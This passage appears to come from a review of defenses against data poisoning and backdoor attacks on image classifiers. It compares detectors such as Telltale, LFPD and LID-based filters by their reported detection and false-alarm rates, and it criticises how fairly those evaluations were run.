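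The method first trains a network on the suspect data, then computes a gradient vector for each image and measures its angle to a reference image's vector. It identifies the attacker's target class because the angles there are more spread out than in other classes. Poisoned and clean images in that class form clearly separate groups, so the method can filter out the poisoned ones. The paper reports better detection than existing activation-based methods.

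*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Telltale, which records how each example's loss changes during training. Telltale discards the epochs before the model converges, compresses the remaining curve and uses a Fourier transform to break it into frequencies. DBSCAN then separates the unusual curves from the rest. Unlike methods that always divide data into two groups, DBSCAN can leave a clean data set almost intact. K-means, set to find two groups, flagged 51 percent of clean images as poisoned when Gao and colleagues used it in place of DBSCAN.

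On CIFAR-10, Telltale caught between 97.2 and 99.9 percent of poisoned images across four kinds of trigger, and wrongly flagged at most 0.23 percent of clean ones. Against Narcissus, an attack that keeps correct labels and poisons only 0.05 percent of the data, it caught 96 percent of the poisoned images, or about 24 of 25, but also wrongly flagged roughly 300 clean ones.

Gao and colleagues claim in their abstract that Telltale achieved at least 95.52 percent detection and at most 0.61 percent false alarms in every test. But in the body of the paper, they report 94.65 percent detection on recordings of spoken digits and 1.24 percent false alarms on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. These differences are small, and Telltale still did better overall than ASSET and CT, the two recent detectors in the comparison. Neither uses LID, so the results do not show how Telltale compares with COLLIDER or the density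 filters used on CLIP.

### Poison that shares the features of clean data

Detectors that measure distances between a network's features work only if those features differ for poisoned and clean samples. In *LFPD*, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 with three attacks designed to break it. Each attack poisoned 0.3 percent of the images and added the trigger to another 0.3 percent without changing their labels. These extra images, called cover samples, make the network's features for poisoned and clean images more alike.

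Two feature-based detectors caught almost none of the poison. A third, which uses the loss, caught at least 85 percent but also flagged 59 to 99 percent of the clean images. Guo and colleagues chose the thresholds knowing which images were poisoned, so a real defender could expect worse results. Their own defense caught all the poison with almost no false alarms, though it needs a small set of clean images.

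They did not test LID. However, COLLIDER and the CLIP filters also compare samples in learned features, so similar attacks could threaten them. Telltale caught 97 percent of the poison in a comparable attack with cover samples, but that attack poisoned 1 percent of the data rather than 0.3 percent.

### What other groups found

In other researchers' tests, LID defenses against malicious labels have tended to fail as the share of wrong labels rises. Bal and colleagues found this with K-LID-SVM, and Augello and colleagues found it with FedCorr.

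Both groups were promoting their own defenses, so they had little reason to tune a competitor's well. A fairer test would give every method the same trusted data and information about the attack. It would also include a simple nearest-neighbor vote, to show whether estimating dimension is worth the extra work.
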